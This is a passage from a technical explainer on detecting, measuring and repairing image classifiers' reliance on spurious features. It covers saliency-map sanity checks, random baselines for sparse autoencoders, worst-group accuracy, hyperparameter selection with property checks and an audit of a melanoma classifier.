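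They tested the method by introducing faults. When they scrambled some weights throughout the encoder, the method attributed 4,271 errors to the encoder and 405 to the last layer. When they scrambled weights in the last layer, it attributed 101 to the encoder and 4,571 to the last layer. But when they damaged only one block within the encoder, it attributed 1,183 errors to the encoder and 3,064 to the last layer, so it can be wrong about a single error.

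For trucks with encoder errors, many of the comparisons that changed most involved wheels or text, with differences of 0.25 to 0.45. The group contained only eight images, so a difference of 0.25 is two images. This justifies testing more trucks with hidden wheels, but not concluding that wheels are the problem.

Hu and colleagues also tried using the grids to flag likely misclassifications during use. This caught 16% of the misclassified images and wrongly flagged about 5% of the correctly classified ones. Rates for individual classes ranged from 50% to 100%, which is hard to reconcile with the overall rate of 16%, and each was based on an average of about four images. The approach also depends on CLIP, whose accuracy was only 14.8% under changes in brightness.

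### Searching for broken rules

Researchers who test a classifier's robustness often look for an adversarial example, a slightly altered image that changes the output. In *Attack logics, not outputs*, Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025) propose searching for an altered image that breaks a rule about concepts, such as

red ∧ octagonal ⇒ stop sign

They would add a simple detector for each concept to a hidden layer and train it on a few labelled images without changing the network. They prefer this to a vision-language model, which may not reliably distinguish similar concepts such as "circle" and "octagon".

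Existing search methods need a score that changes gradually, so the rule gets a degree of truth between 0 and 1. One way to calculate it is

truth = 1 − red × octagonal × (1 − stop sign)

For a photograph with scores of 0.9 for red, 0.8 for octagonal and 0.95 for stop sign, the rule's truth is 1 − 0.72 × 0.05 = 0.96. If a small alteration lowers the stop sign score to 0.1 and leaves the others unchanged, the truth drops to 0.35. An ordinary attack might succeed by making the network stop detecting red, but that would not break this rule, because the network must still detect both red and octagonal for the rule to be broken.

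Dankworth and Schwalbe expect such examples to be especially useful for retraining, but they had not yet run experiments. A broken rule is not enough to identify what went wrong. An alteration too small to see leaves the sign red and octagonal, so the classifier should still recognise it. But an invisible alteration could also break the rule "not octagonal ⇒ not a stop sign" by making the octagon detector miss the shape while the classifier correctly outputs "stop sign". The detector would then be at fault, and retraining the classifier to satisfy the rule could teach it to reject a real stop sign.

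## Testing whether an explanation can be trusted

Heatmaps and labelled features can mislead a developer just as a faulty octagon detector can, so researchers test the explanation methods too.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two randomisation tests for heatmap methods, also called saliency methods. One test scrambles the classifier's weights, and the other scrambles its training labels.

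### Scrambling the weights

The weight test starts with a heatmap for a trained network. The researchers replace the weights of the last layer with random numbers, compute the heatmap again and compare it with the original. They then randomize the next layer down as well, and continue until no trained weights remain. For Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet, this took 17 steps. A variant randomizes one layer at a time and leaves the others intact.

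| Method | How it scores a pixel | Effect of scrambling |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | how much the class score changes when the pixel changes slightly | heatmap changes |
| Grad-CAM | adds up the last convolutional layer's activation maps, weighted by their effect on the class score | heatmap changes |
| Gradient × input | multiplies the gradient by the pixel's value | looks similar, but signs change |
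| Integrated Gradients | averages gradients as the picture fades in from black, then multiplies by the pixel's value | looks similar, but signs change |
| Guided Backprop | computes the gradient but discards negative values at each layer | hardly any change |
| Guided Grad-CAM | multiplies Guided Backprop by Grad-CAM | hardly any change |

With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible after the researchers scrambled several blocks of layers. They also computed the rank correlation between the original and new heatmaps, which is 1 when both put the pixels in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. The correlation stayed high when they ignored the signs of the pixel values, but with the signs included, it fell to zero almost as soon as they scrambled the top layers. The sign indicates whether a pixel counts for or against the class, so the heatmap had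 lost that information but kept the shape of the bird.

### Shuffling the labels

For the label test, the researchers shuffle the training labels at random and train a new network until it gets more than 95% of the training images right. The network can do this only by memorising the labels, and its accuracy on new images is no better than chance. A useful heatmap should look different for this network than for one trained on the correct labels.

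Gradient heatmaps changed substantially, but on a handwritten 0, Guided Backprop still gave positive scores to most of the digit. Integrated Gradients also kept the digit's shape, though with different signs. Someone who saw only these heatmaps could easily have thought they were sensible explanations, even though the network had learned nothing about digits.

### Why an edge detector can look like an explanation

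An edge detector is a filter that marks sharp changes in brightness. It uses no classifier, but Adebayo and colleagues found that its output closely resembles some heatmaps. One reason is that some heatmap methods multiply their scores by the input. In an image of a handwritten digit, the background pixels are 0 and the ink pixels are close to 1. Multiplying them by random numbers leaves the background at 0 and gives the ink random values, so the result always has the shape of the digit.

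A convolutional network can also pick out edges without any training. For example, suppose a row of six pixels has brightness 1, 1, 1, 3, 3, 3, and an arbitrary filter multiplies each pixel by −2 and adds the next one. The five results are −1, −1, 1, −3 and −3. If the network sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest, its output depends only on the third and fourth pixels. The gradient for the six pixels is then 0, 0, −2, 1, 0, 0, which marks the edge. Not every filter marks edges this way, but a layer contains many filters. People find such heatmaps convincing because they expect a classifier to look at the outline of an object.

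### What a failed test proves

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that some methods failed the sanity checks because of the pictures used. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a correct heatmap for a trained network has to highlight the digit, and a heatmap for a random network may well do the same. They therefore designed tasks in which only part of the picture mattered. In one, they put two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the object that belonged to a fixed list, which included espresso but not baboon. Guided Backprop highlighted only the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for a random one. Both Guided Backprop and the plain gradient passed on these tasks, so the test gave no reason to prefer either.

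Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the weight test to rank methods. SSIM, a common measure of similarity between two heatmaps A and B, includes the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two heatmaps, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. For two heatmaps of pure noise, the covariance is about zero, and so is this factor. Noise therefore scores about as well as possible on the test, although it explains nothing, and a noisy method can beat a cleaner one for the same reason.

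Scrambling from the top also leaves the lower layers intact at first. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no later layer can, so a faithful heatmap should leave the lake blank both before and after the scrambling. When Binder and colleagues blurred each heatmap's highest-rated regions and tracked the effect on the output, Guided Backprop and layer-wise relevance propagation, the method from the horse study, both did better than the plain gradient. Five of the six researchers had worked on the horse study and had an interest in the outcome, but their argument about noise is mathematical and holds regardless.

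These objections weaken the rankings of methods more than the original evidence that some methods fail. Guided Backprop's heatmaps barely changed even after every layer was randomized, when the network had no trained features left for them to reflect. Yona and Greenfeld's explanation could still apply there, so a developer should run the test on the task at hand and not rely on a published list of good and bad methods. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extends both tests beyond ordinary classifiers to programs that locate objects in a picture.

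### Random baselines for other explanations

Other kinds of explanation besides heatmaps can also look plausible for a random network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from an experiment in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people. The standard analysis of the time found brain regions that seemed to respond. The paper recommends treating the randomisation test as a statistical test, in which a result counts only if it differs clearly from the results for randomised versions of the same network.

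Suppose a simple classifier can detect rulers from the activations of a network trained on skin images with 92% accuracy. If it also reaches 90% on copies of the network with scrambled weights, the 92% is little evidence that training taught the network about rulers, because even random layers preserve much of the information in the picture. The paper calls passing such a test "a low bar" because several incompatible explanations can fit the same network equally well.

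Sparse autoencoders, the add-on networks that split activations into features, have done poorly against random baselines. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. They scored each feature much as Chiaburu and colleagues did, by how well a language model's description of it predicted where it was active. In the larger models, the scores for random copies were close to those for trained ones. The usual score did not reflect that features in random copies mostly responded to one word or word fragment at every depth, while the later layers of trained models had features that covered a wider range.

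Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model intact and restricted the autoencoder instead. Each feature has a direction, which determines what it adds to the reconstruction, and a trigger, which determines when it is active. The researchers kept either the directions or the triggers at or near their random starting values. The table gives their results for one autoencoder design on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model.

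| Measure | Fully trained | Directions kept near random start | Directions fixed at random | Triggers fixed at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variation reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Accuracy of the best single feature at detecting a concept | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Success at editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

No restricted version matched the trained autoencoder on every measure. Full training was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on detecting concepts and in 20 of 30 on editing facts. Training therefore helps, but a score of 0.7 is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features.

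Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. Four autoencoder designs each reconstructed about 71% of the variation. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were common. If real networks behave similarly, an autoencoder is especially likely to miss a spurious property that appears in few images.

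On the image model CLIP, the researchers compared features only by eye, and the trained features were not always clearer than random ones. Klotz and colleagues' image edits did separate the two, but their untrained autoencoders had learned nothing, so they were easier to tell apart from trained ones than partly trained autoencoders would be.

### When nobody mentions the shortcut

An explanation method can pass a randomisation test and still not help people discover that a classifier relies on a spurious cue, such as a ruler in the image. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this more directly in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using hand X-rays, which a network sorted into five age groups, as well as knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images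 of one class, such as children before puberty.

The researchers then checked that the network had learned the shortcut by adding the same signal to images it had put in other classes. They counted the network as spurious if more than 85% of these images moved to the class associated with the signal. They counted a network as normal if fewer than 10% moved, whichever signal they added.

The table uses SSIM to compare heatmaps for the hand X-rays with the tag. A value of 1 means two heatmaps are identical. SmoothGrad averages gradient heatmaps over noisy copies of the image.

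| Heatmaps compared | Preferred value | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal: spurious network on a tagged image, against an ideal map of the tag alone | high | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Unknown signal: spurious and normal networks on an untagged image | low | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| False alarm: normal and spurious networks on a tagged image | low | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
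| False alarm: normal network on a tagged image, against an ideal map of the tag alone | low | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

A developer who knows about the tag can see it highlighted in the heatmap of a tagged X-ray, but the heatmaps also highlighted the tag for normal networks that ignored it. On the dog photographs, the gradient heatmap matched the tag better for the normal network (0.76) than for the spurious one (0.71). A highlighted tag is therefore only a reason to run a property check.

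The figures for the unknown signal are harder to interpret. A similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 is only weak on the researchers' own scale, so the heatmaps of untagged hands did differ between the two networks. It is hard to tell how much of this difference the tag caused without knowing how much two normal networks differ. A developer normally has only one network and so could not make this comparison, and an odd heatmap of an untagged hand contains no tag to notice. With the blurred background, none of the four methods worked reliably even when the developer knew what to look for.

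The researchers also tested TCAV, which measures how sensitive a class is to a concept the user defines with example images. When the user tested for each shortcut, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur. When the user tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist, it found no significant sign of a shortcut. Another method, which ranks training images by their influence on a decision, brought up tagged training images, provided that the developer started from a tagged image.

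In a user study, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of the participants had trained a model before. The researchers warned one group about possible spurious signals and told the other nothing. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal classifier, no warning | Normal classifier, warning | Spurious classifier, no warning | Spurious classifier, warning |
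|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the spurious classifier. Without a warning, the explanations still lowered its median rating from 4 to 3, but 3 is neutral, and a developer under pressure to release a product might well ignore a neutral rating.

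### Detecting deliberately faulty networks

Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, gave explanation methods an easier task, with sound networks for comparison. They trained 12 ordinary ResNet-50s that differed only in their random seed, and collected 24 more with deliberate faults. For each picture, they computed an anomaly score:

A = (average distance from the suspect network's heatmap to the 12 ordinary ones) / (average distance between the ordinary ones)

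A method detected a fault if the faulty network's average score over 50 pictures was higher than that of every ordinary network. Ten of the faults, such as training on very noisy pictures, affected the network's behaviour in general, and every method detected at least nine of them. The other 14 affected its behaviour only on certain pictures, and the table shows how many of these each method detected. One of the methods uses caricatures, which are generated pictures that exaggerate what a layer responds to.

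| Fault | Networks | Guided Backprop | Integrated Gradients | Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM | Caricatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden trigger that changes the output | 6 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Class number printed on training images | 4 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One class missing from training | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Faces blurred in training | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Grad-CAM passed the 2018 randomisation tests but detected only one of the four networks trained with printed class numbers, while Guided Backprop failed the tests and detected two. The sample is small, but these results don't support the idea that methods that pass a randomisation test are better at finding shortcuts.

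Denain and Steinhardt also checked whether the anomaly score was higher for the pictures that triggered the fault. For hidden triggers, the heatmap methods' scores picked out these pictures almost perfectly, but across all methods and faults, 54% of the results were no better than chance. Integrated Gradients detected the network trained with a class number on every image, but its scores did not distinguish pictures with a number from those without. Developers rarely have a dozen fault-free copies of a network for comparison, so a method that fails this test is unlikely to do better in practice, and one that passes may still fail there.

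### Methods that search for the unexpected

Researchers have nevertheless found shortcuts they didn't already know about. Lapuschkin and colleagues found the blue padding around aeroplane pictures by grouping heatmaps, and Dreyer and colleagues used SemanticLens to find the palm trees in the ox class. These findings are consistent with the X-ray results, because both methods searched collections that contained the spurious property. But they don't show how many other shortcuts the same methods missed.

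Newer methods can also miss spurious properties. *ShortcutProbe* (2025) looks for features shared by images that belong to different classes but that the classifier assigned to the same class. It needs no labels for the spurious property, but it relies on the classifier's mistakes, so it can't detect a spurious property that matches the class perfectly.

Researchers can count the shortcuts an explanation method misses if they plant the shortcuts themselves. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) reports a test with five planted correlations, four of which the classifiers learned as shortcuts. The method described three of the four clearly and described the fourth, which was wind, as a continuous sound. It raised no false alarms for classifiers that had learned no shortcut.

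Detecting three out of four is encouraging, but the true detection rate could still be anywhere from about 20% to 99%. Many image benchmarks also plant small visible patches, such as the corner patches in Decoy-MNIST, a dataset used in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025). A method that finds these patches could still miss a blurred background.

### What a clean report is worth

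If an explanation points to a ruler, the developer can use a property check to confirm that the classifier relies on it. The check also exposes most false alarms. Heatmaps highlighted the hospital tag for normal networks too, but adding the tag to other images changed the predicted class of fewer than 10% of them. *UNMASK* (2026) combines discovery with this kind of causal check for text classifiers.

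If an explanation points to nothing suspicious, the developer has no particular property to change. How reassuring this is depends on how often the method detects a shortcut that is there. Let p be the probability, before the check, that the classifier relies on a shortcut, and d the probability that the method would detect it. If the method never raises false alarms, the probability of a shortcut after a clean report is

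p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + 1 − p]

With p at 30%, a clean report lowers the probability of a shortcut to about 10% if d is 75%, but only to about 26% if d is 20%. For a kind of shortcut that the method never detects, the probability stays at 30%, however many images the developer inspects. A second method helps only if it can detect shortcuts that the first one misses.

A developer can estimate d by planting shortcuts in a copy of the training data, training a classifier on it, and asking a colleague who doesn't know about the shortcuts to look for problems. The shortcuts should vary in how common they are. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes an experiment of this kind, in which the share of dog pictures with a coloured square varied from 0% to 100% in 17 steps. The researchers then put the same square on pictures of ships to measure how much each classifier relied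 on it. Without that measurement, a developer could conclude that the colleague had missed a shortcut when the classifier had never learned it.

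## Using property checks to choose training settings

Developers usually try many combinations of *hyperparameters*, the settings that they choose and that training does not adjust, such as the learning rate (the size of each training step). They usually keep the version that is most accurate on images held back from training. Accuracy rules out bad settings. In the handwriting classifier that Whitten and colleagues built, changing the vote weighting alone moved accuracy on MNIST from 52.4% to 95.5%. But accuracy is a poor way to choose among the best settings, because the resulting classifiers often score almost the same while relying on different properties.

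### Classifiers that tie on the test

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues named this problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). A training procedure is *underspecified* when it can produce many classifiers that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. These classifiers can behave very differently in use, although developers tend to treat them as interchangeable.

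In one experiment, the researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples. Each copy classified about 75.9% of ordinary test images correctly, but their accuracy on corrupted images varied. Classifiers of retina and skin images showed the same problem. These experiments mainly varied the seed, so they provide little evidence about hyperparameters. But an apparent difference between two settings can come from the seeds alone, so a developer should train each setting with several seeds before comparing them.

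Choosing by accuracy can also favour the wrong classifier, as in the ruler example. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off, for a form of linear regression, between the loss on test data from the same source as the training data and how strongly the output follows a spurious feature. A search for the lowest loss may therefore favour settings that make the model rely more on that feature.

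### Worst-group accuracy

One remedy is to look at accuracy within groups. *NeuronTune* (2025) gives the usual definition, in which a group g combines a class with the presence or absence of a spurious property, and D_g is the set of test images in that group:

worst-group accuracy = min over g of accuracy(f, D_g)

Suppose that 80% of a set of skin images show either a malignant lesion with a ruler beside it or a benign lesion without one, so predicting malignancy from the ruler alone gives the right answer. These images are the majority group, and the other 20% are the minority group. A developer compares two training settings.

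| Setting | Majority group (80%) | Minority group (20%) | All images | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 70% | 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 70 = 90% | 70% |
| B | 90.5% | 88% | 0.8 × 90.5 + 0.2 × 88 = 90% | 88% |

Each setting gets 100 of 1,000 images wrong, but 60 of A's errors fall in the minority group, compared with 24 of B's. If m is the majority group's share of the images, A's accuracy in percent is 70 + 25m and B's is 88 + 2.5m. These are equal only at m = 0.8, which is the share in this test set. At a clinic where the ruler is right half the time (m = 0.5), A's accuracy drops to 82.5% and B's to 89.25%. If the test set had contained 90% majority images, A would have scored 92.5% and B 90.25%, and the developer would have picked A.

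A low score in the minority group may mean that the classifier uses rulers, or only that the lesions in that group are harder to classify, for example because doctors lay no ruler beside very small ones. A property check can distinguish these explanations because it adds or removes the ruler without changing the lesion.

### A procedure for choosing

A developer can build property checks into the choice as follows:

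1. Write down the checks and the result that counts as a pass before training anything.
2. Train the candidates, each with several seeds.
3. Discard every candidate that fails a check.
4. Choose the most accurate of the rest on validation images.
5. Repeat the checks and the accuracy test on data that played no part in steps 3 and 4.

In this invented example, the check pastes a ruler onto benign images that the classifier labelled correctly. A candidate passes if it then labels no more than 5% of them "malignant".

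| Candidate | Accuracy on validation images | Benign images that turn "malignant" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.2% | 38% |
| 2 | 90.4% | 3% |
| 3 | 90.1% | 12% |
| 4 | 88.7% | 1% |

Candidates 2 and 4 pass, and the developer chooses candidate 2, which is 0.8 percentage points less accurate than candidate 1. Combining both columns into a single score would be riskier, because a little extra accuracy could then offset a candidate's reliance on rulers. The 5% limit is still a judgement, and it should depend on how much harm a false alarm does.

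The accuracy step is necessary too, because a classifier that outputs "benign" for every image passes the check: adding a ruler never changes its output. If all the candidates fail, the developer has to change the data or repair the classifier by retraining it.

### Settings that make concepts easier to read

Some training settings make a network easier to check. Dreyer and colleagues trained several networks on a small part of ImageNet and scored the neurons in the last hidden layer. *Clarity* is the average cosine similarity between the image crops that activate a neuron most. *Redundancy* measures how closely each neuron's average vector matches that of the most similar other neuron, averaged over the layer. They also used their measure of mixing, which is high when a neuron responds to unrelated things.

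The two settings tested were drop-out and a sparsity penalty. Drop-out switches off a random share of the neurons, here 40%, at each training step. The sparsity penalty adds λ times the average size of the nonzero activations to the loss, where the strength λ is 80 here. Each cell in the table gives the score in percent, first without the setting and then with it. VGG-13 (BN) is a version of VGG-13 that also rescales its activations during training.

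| Network | Drop-out: clarity | Drop-out: redundancy | Sparsity: clarity | Sparsity: mixing | Sparsity: redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-13 | 41.8 / 47.1 | 81.6 / 85.1 | 41.8 / 52.1 | 83.3 / 83.2 | 81.6 / 52.9 |
| VGG-13 (BN) | 35.5 / 39.6 | 79.1 / 81.6 | 35.6 / 48.0 | 84.8 / 71.8 | 79.1 / 82.8 |
| ResNet-34 | 45.0 / 44.0 | 84.3 / 83.4 | 45.0 / 60.2 | 91.5 / 67.0 | 84.4 / 44.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 47.1 / 47.9 | 88.9 / 89.6 | 47.7 / 56.4 | 89.3 / 87.7 | 89.1 / 70.7 |

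Drop-out made the VGG networks' concepts clearer but more redundant, and hardly affected the ResNets. The redundancy makes sense, because a network that can lose any neuron during training does better with spares. But it makes an audit harder, because a developer who finds one ruler neuron may overlook its near-copies. The sparsity penalty improved all three measures, except that redundancy rose in VGG-13 (BN).

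Longer training had less consistent effects. Dreyer and colleagues compared two ResNet-50s trained on all of ImageNet, one of them more extensively. The less trained network used one mop-like concept for both mops and the Komondor, a dog with a corded white coat, while the other had a separate concept for the dog. But on the small subset, training for 400 passes through the data instead of about 40 lowered ResNet-34's clarity from 45.7% to 43.3%. The researchers suspect that networks memorise a small dataset more easily.

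The researchers report 218 participants in the user study behind these measures, which equals the number of answer sets they kept, out of 306, after discarding people who did not clearly beat guessing. The measures therefore match the judgement of fairly attentive people. But they score only how readable a concept is, so a neuron that responds only to rulers has excellent clarity. The sparsity penalty would help a developer find that neuron, but these experiments did not test whether the penalty makes the network rely less on rulers.

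### Settings that change reliance on a shortcut

In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) tested whether networks relied on spurious features. In one of their datasets, the colour of a handwritten digit matched its class in 97.5% of the training images. They measured accuracy on images where colour no longer predicted the class. Across several datasets and types of network, higher learning rates improved accuracy on such tests, up to the point where training became unstable. They also varied batch size, momentum, penalties on the weights and two specialised training methods. None was consistently better than a high learning rate at producing networks that had this robustness, used the valid feature and were easy to compress.

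Their explanation starts from the fact that networks tend to learn the easy shortcut first. At that stage a network is right wherever the shortcut holds and wrong on the exceptions. Large training steps make its outputs grow quickly, so its mistakes become very confident. For a two-class network that favours one class by a margin of m, the loss on an image is

ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ) if the class is right, and ln(1 + eᵐ) if it is wrong

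Suppose 25 of 1,000 skin images go against the ruler pattern and the network follows the ruler on all 1,000. With m = 2, those 25 exceptions account for 30% of the total loss. With m = 6, they account for 98%, so they almost entirely determine the training updates, which push the network away from the ruler. With small steps, the network can keep the shortcut and gradually memorise the exceptions. In the experiments, networks whose loss came mostly from exceptions at some point in training later did much better without the shortcut.

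Barsbey and colleagues describe this account as incomplete. They also assume that the valid feature predicts the training labels perfectly. Real diagnoses contain errors, and a mislabelled image also produces a confident "mistake", so the benefit could be smaller for medical data.

Weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero during training, has mixed effects. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022), a network trained on celebrity photographs without weight decay had the lowest worst-group accuracy, about 5% below the best setting, but the highest after the researchers refitted its last layer. Evidently the network had learned good features, but its original last layer weighted them badly. A developer who plans to repair a classifier this way should therefore compare settings after refitting.

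For skin images, *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* reports that weight decay was among the most important settings for methods that penalise a network for using regions people have marked as irrelevant. The accuracy of four of these methods did not depend on how many images were marked, but the accuracy of another collapsed when no images were marked, whatever the weight decay.

A setting that protects against one fault can worsen another. Adversarial training, for example, uses slightly altered images to make a network harder to fool, but in earlier research summarised in *Corner Cases* (2025), it increased reliance on spurious features. The paper also cites a study of ImageNet models in which the training data affected this reliance more than the training method did.

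Making the model larger does not reliably fix the problem either. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) examined reward models, which here score another model's answers about pictures. Versions with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters all did poorly on some unfamiliar data because they scored answers partly from the text alone. A training method aimed at this shortcut raised average accuracy on unfamiliar data by 6.4, 6.8 and 10.4 points respectively, so the largest model gained the most. The shortcut resembles that of the chest radiology model that was never given an X-ray, although reward models are not ordinary classifiers.

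Changing when training stops may not help much against shortcuts. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves for a simple artificial task that the network learns the shortcut first, that the shortcut delays learning of the valid feature, and that the network keeps the shortcut afterwards. In such a case, stopping early leaves a network with only the shortcut, and training for longer adds the valid feature without removing the shortcut.

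### Choosing without group labels

Computing worst-group accuracy requires labels that record which validation images contain the spurious property. Researchers often train without these labels but still rely on them to choose a model. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) states that every method in its comparison used group labels for the final selection, including those designed to train without them.

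When group labels are missing, *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) uses accuracy on the worst class, a common substitute for worst-group accuracy. This measure would not reveal the failure of the ruler classifier from the invented collection of 1,000 skin images. That classifier gets 450 of 500 images right in each class, so its worst-class accuracy is 90%, even though its worst-group accuracy is zero.

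Another option is to infer the groups. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) does this by running each training image through the trained network twice and measuring its sensitivity to a perturbation. On Waterbirds, a dataset of images of land and water birds on matching or mismatched backgrounds, rebalancing the training data with the inferred groups raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%. Using the true group labels gave 85.8%.

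Inferred groups can also be badly wrong. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, grouped heatmaps by similarity, as in the horse study. This worked almost perfectly when the shortcut was background brightness. When the shortcut was a watermark's opacity, only 20% of the images in one inferred minority group belonged there. They then used labels inferred this way to rank settings for a repair method, and among the top 20 settings, validation scores did not predict performance on new images.

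They also describe *feedback accuracy*, a measure that needs no group labels. An image generator alters each picture just enough to change the classifier's output, and a person judges whether the true class has changed too. If the generator changed the output from "not smiling" to "smiling" by altering only the watermark, the person will disagree with the classifier. The score is the share of pictures on which the person agrees. A property check that pastes in a ruler takes even less work, since the developer knows which images have been edited, but it tests only how the classifier responds to rulers.

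### Overfitting to the check

The main objection to this approach is that a search for settings that pass a check will find some, whether or not the classifier is sound. Small samples make this more likely. Delzer and Bender used validation sets with only two images from each minority group, to imitate rare medical cases. Suppose 20 candidates all rely on the shortcut and each classifies half of the minority images correctly. Each has a one in four chance of getting both validation images right. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.75²⁰, or 99.7%. With 40 minority images and a pass mark of 32, the chance that at least one passes would be about 0.2%.

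The experiments support this. For one repair method, Delzer and Bender had to choose which network layer to modify. On photographs of blond and non-blond people, validation scores were highest for layer 1, but layer 6 did best on new images. On microscope images of ovarian follicles, the chosen version averaged 76.6% across the groups in the test data, but changing one setting would have given 81.1%.

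*ShakyPrepend* (2026) recommends choosing settings by worst-group loss only when there is enough data. Doing so reduced that loss with 26,000 training examples but was unreliable with 260, where for one method it gave a higher worst-group loss than choosing by overall loss. A developer with few minority images may therefore do better to create more by editing than to rank candidate settings on the few available.

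Averaging over seeds also reduces the role of luck. *SpurCon* (2026), which trains classifiers for medical images, shortlists settings by mean worst-group accuracy and then picks the one with the highest mean minus standard deviation. Suppose three seeds give 84%, 85% and 86% with one setting and 75%, 88% and 95% with another. The second has the higher mean, 86% against 85%, but subtracting the standard deviation gives 84% for the first and about 76% for the second, so the rule picks the first, more stable setting.

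More images and more seeds do not help if the check is too narrow. A search that always pastes in the same scale bar may select a classifier that ignores that bar but still reacts to others. One defence is to choose the settings using three of Winkler and colleagues' six scale bar designs and keep the other three for confirmation. If a check wrongly passes an unsound classifier 5% of the time, the chance that at least one of 20 unsound candidates passes is 64%. A separate check with the same error rate would pass the chosen candidate only 5% of the time, provided the two checks do not share a weakness.

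If the chosen candidate fails on the confirmation data and the developer tries another, those data have become part of the search, and the next candidate needs fresh ones. It also helps to limit the number of candidates and to treat the check as pass or fail, because a search that keeps improving the score has more chances to select a candidate that scores well only because of the check's quirks.

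Candidates that pass can still differ in any property that nobody checked. For example, a setting that makes a classifier ignore rulers may leave it relying on surgical ink. If ink predicts melanoma in the validation images, choosing the most accurate of the remaining candidates could favour that classifier.

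## Repairing a classifier after a spurious property is found

A developer has to repair a classifier when every candidate fails its property checks or when a fault turns up in one that is already trained. Dreyer and colleagues, who audited the ox class with SemanticLens, also found faults in a melanoma classifier, repaired it, and tested the repair.

### Auditing a melanoma classifier

The classifier was a VGG-16 network that sorted skin images from the public ISIC 2019 collection into "melanoma" and "other". For the valid properties, the researchers mostly followed the ABCDE rule, a checklist dermatologists use to recognise melanoma by eye.

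| Letter | Warning sign | Phrases in the audit |
|---|---|---|
| A | asymmetry | "asymmetric lesion", "uneven form" |
| B | irregular border | "ragged border", "notched border" |
| C | varied colour | "blue-white veil", "multicolored" |
| D | large diameter | "large lesion", "larger than 6mm" |
| E | evolving, or changing over time | "crusty surface", "bleeding" |

A single photograph can't show change over time, so the phrases for E describe what a changing lesion may look like. The researchers also added signs of harmless moles and other skin diseases, such as "regular border". Their list of spurious properties included hair, plasters, red skin, rulers, ink and dark corners.

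SemanticLens matched some of the 512 neurons in the penultimate layer to valid properties such as the blue-white veil, but it matched neuron 272 to red skin, neuron 508 to blue plasters and neuron 403 to scale bars. Red skin and plasters contributed strongly to the output "other", while scale bars contributed slightly more to "melanoma". The test set contained no melanomas with red skin or a plaster, so counting errors by group could not have shown how the classifier would handle such a melanoma.

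### Pruning against retraining

Dreyer and colleagues tried two repairs. In the first, they pruned 40 of the 512 neurons, with no further training. In the second, they looked through the images that most activated the spurious neurons, removed affected images from the training data, and retrained the network. During retraining, they pasted artefacts onto randomly chosen images so that an artefact no longer predicted the class.

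Both repairs improved accuracy on images without artefacts, with melanoma accuracy rising from 71.4% to 72.8%. Melanomas are a minority of the 2,533 test images, so the gain amounts to fewer than 20 images and could be due to chance.

The researchers then inserted each spurious property into clean test images. They cut plasters and rulers out of real photographs and pasted them in. For red skin, they mixed every pixel's red, green and blue values with a fixed colour:

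new colour = 0.7 × old colour + 0.3 × (231, 128, 151)

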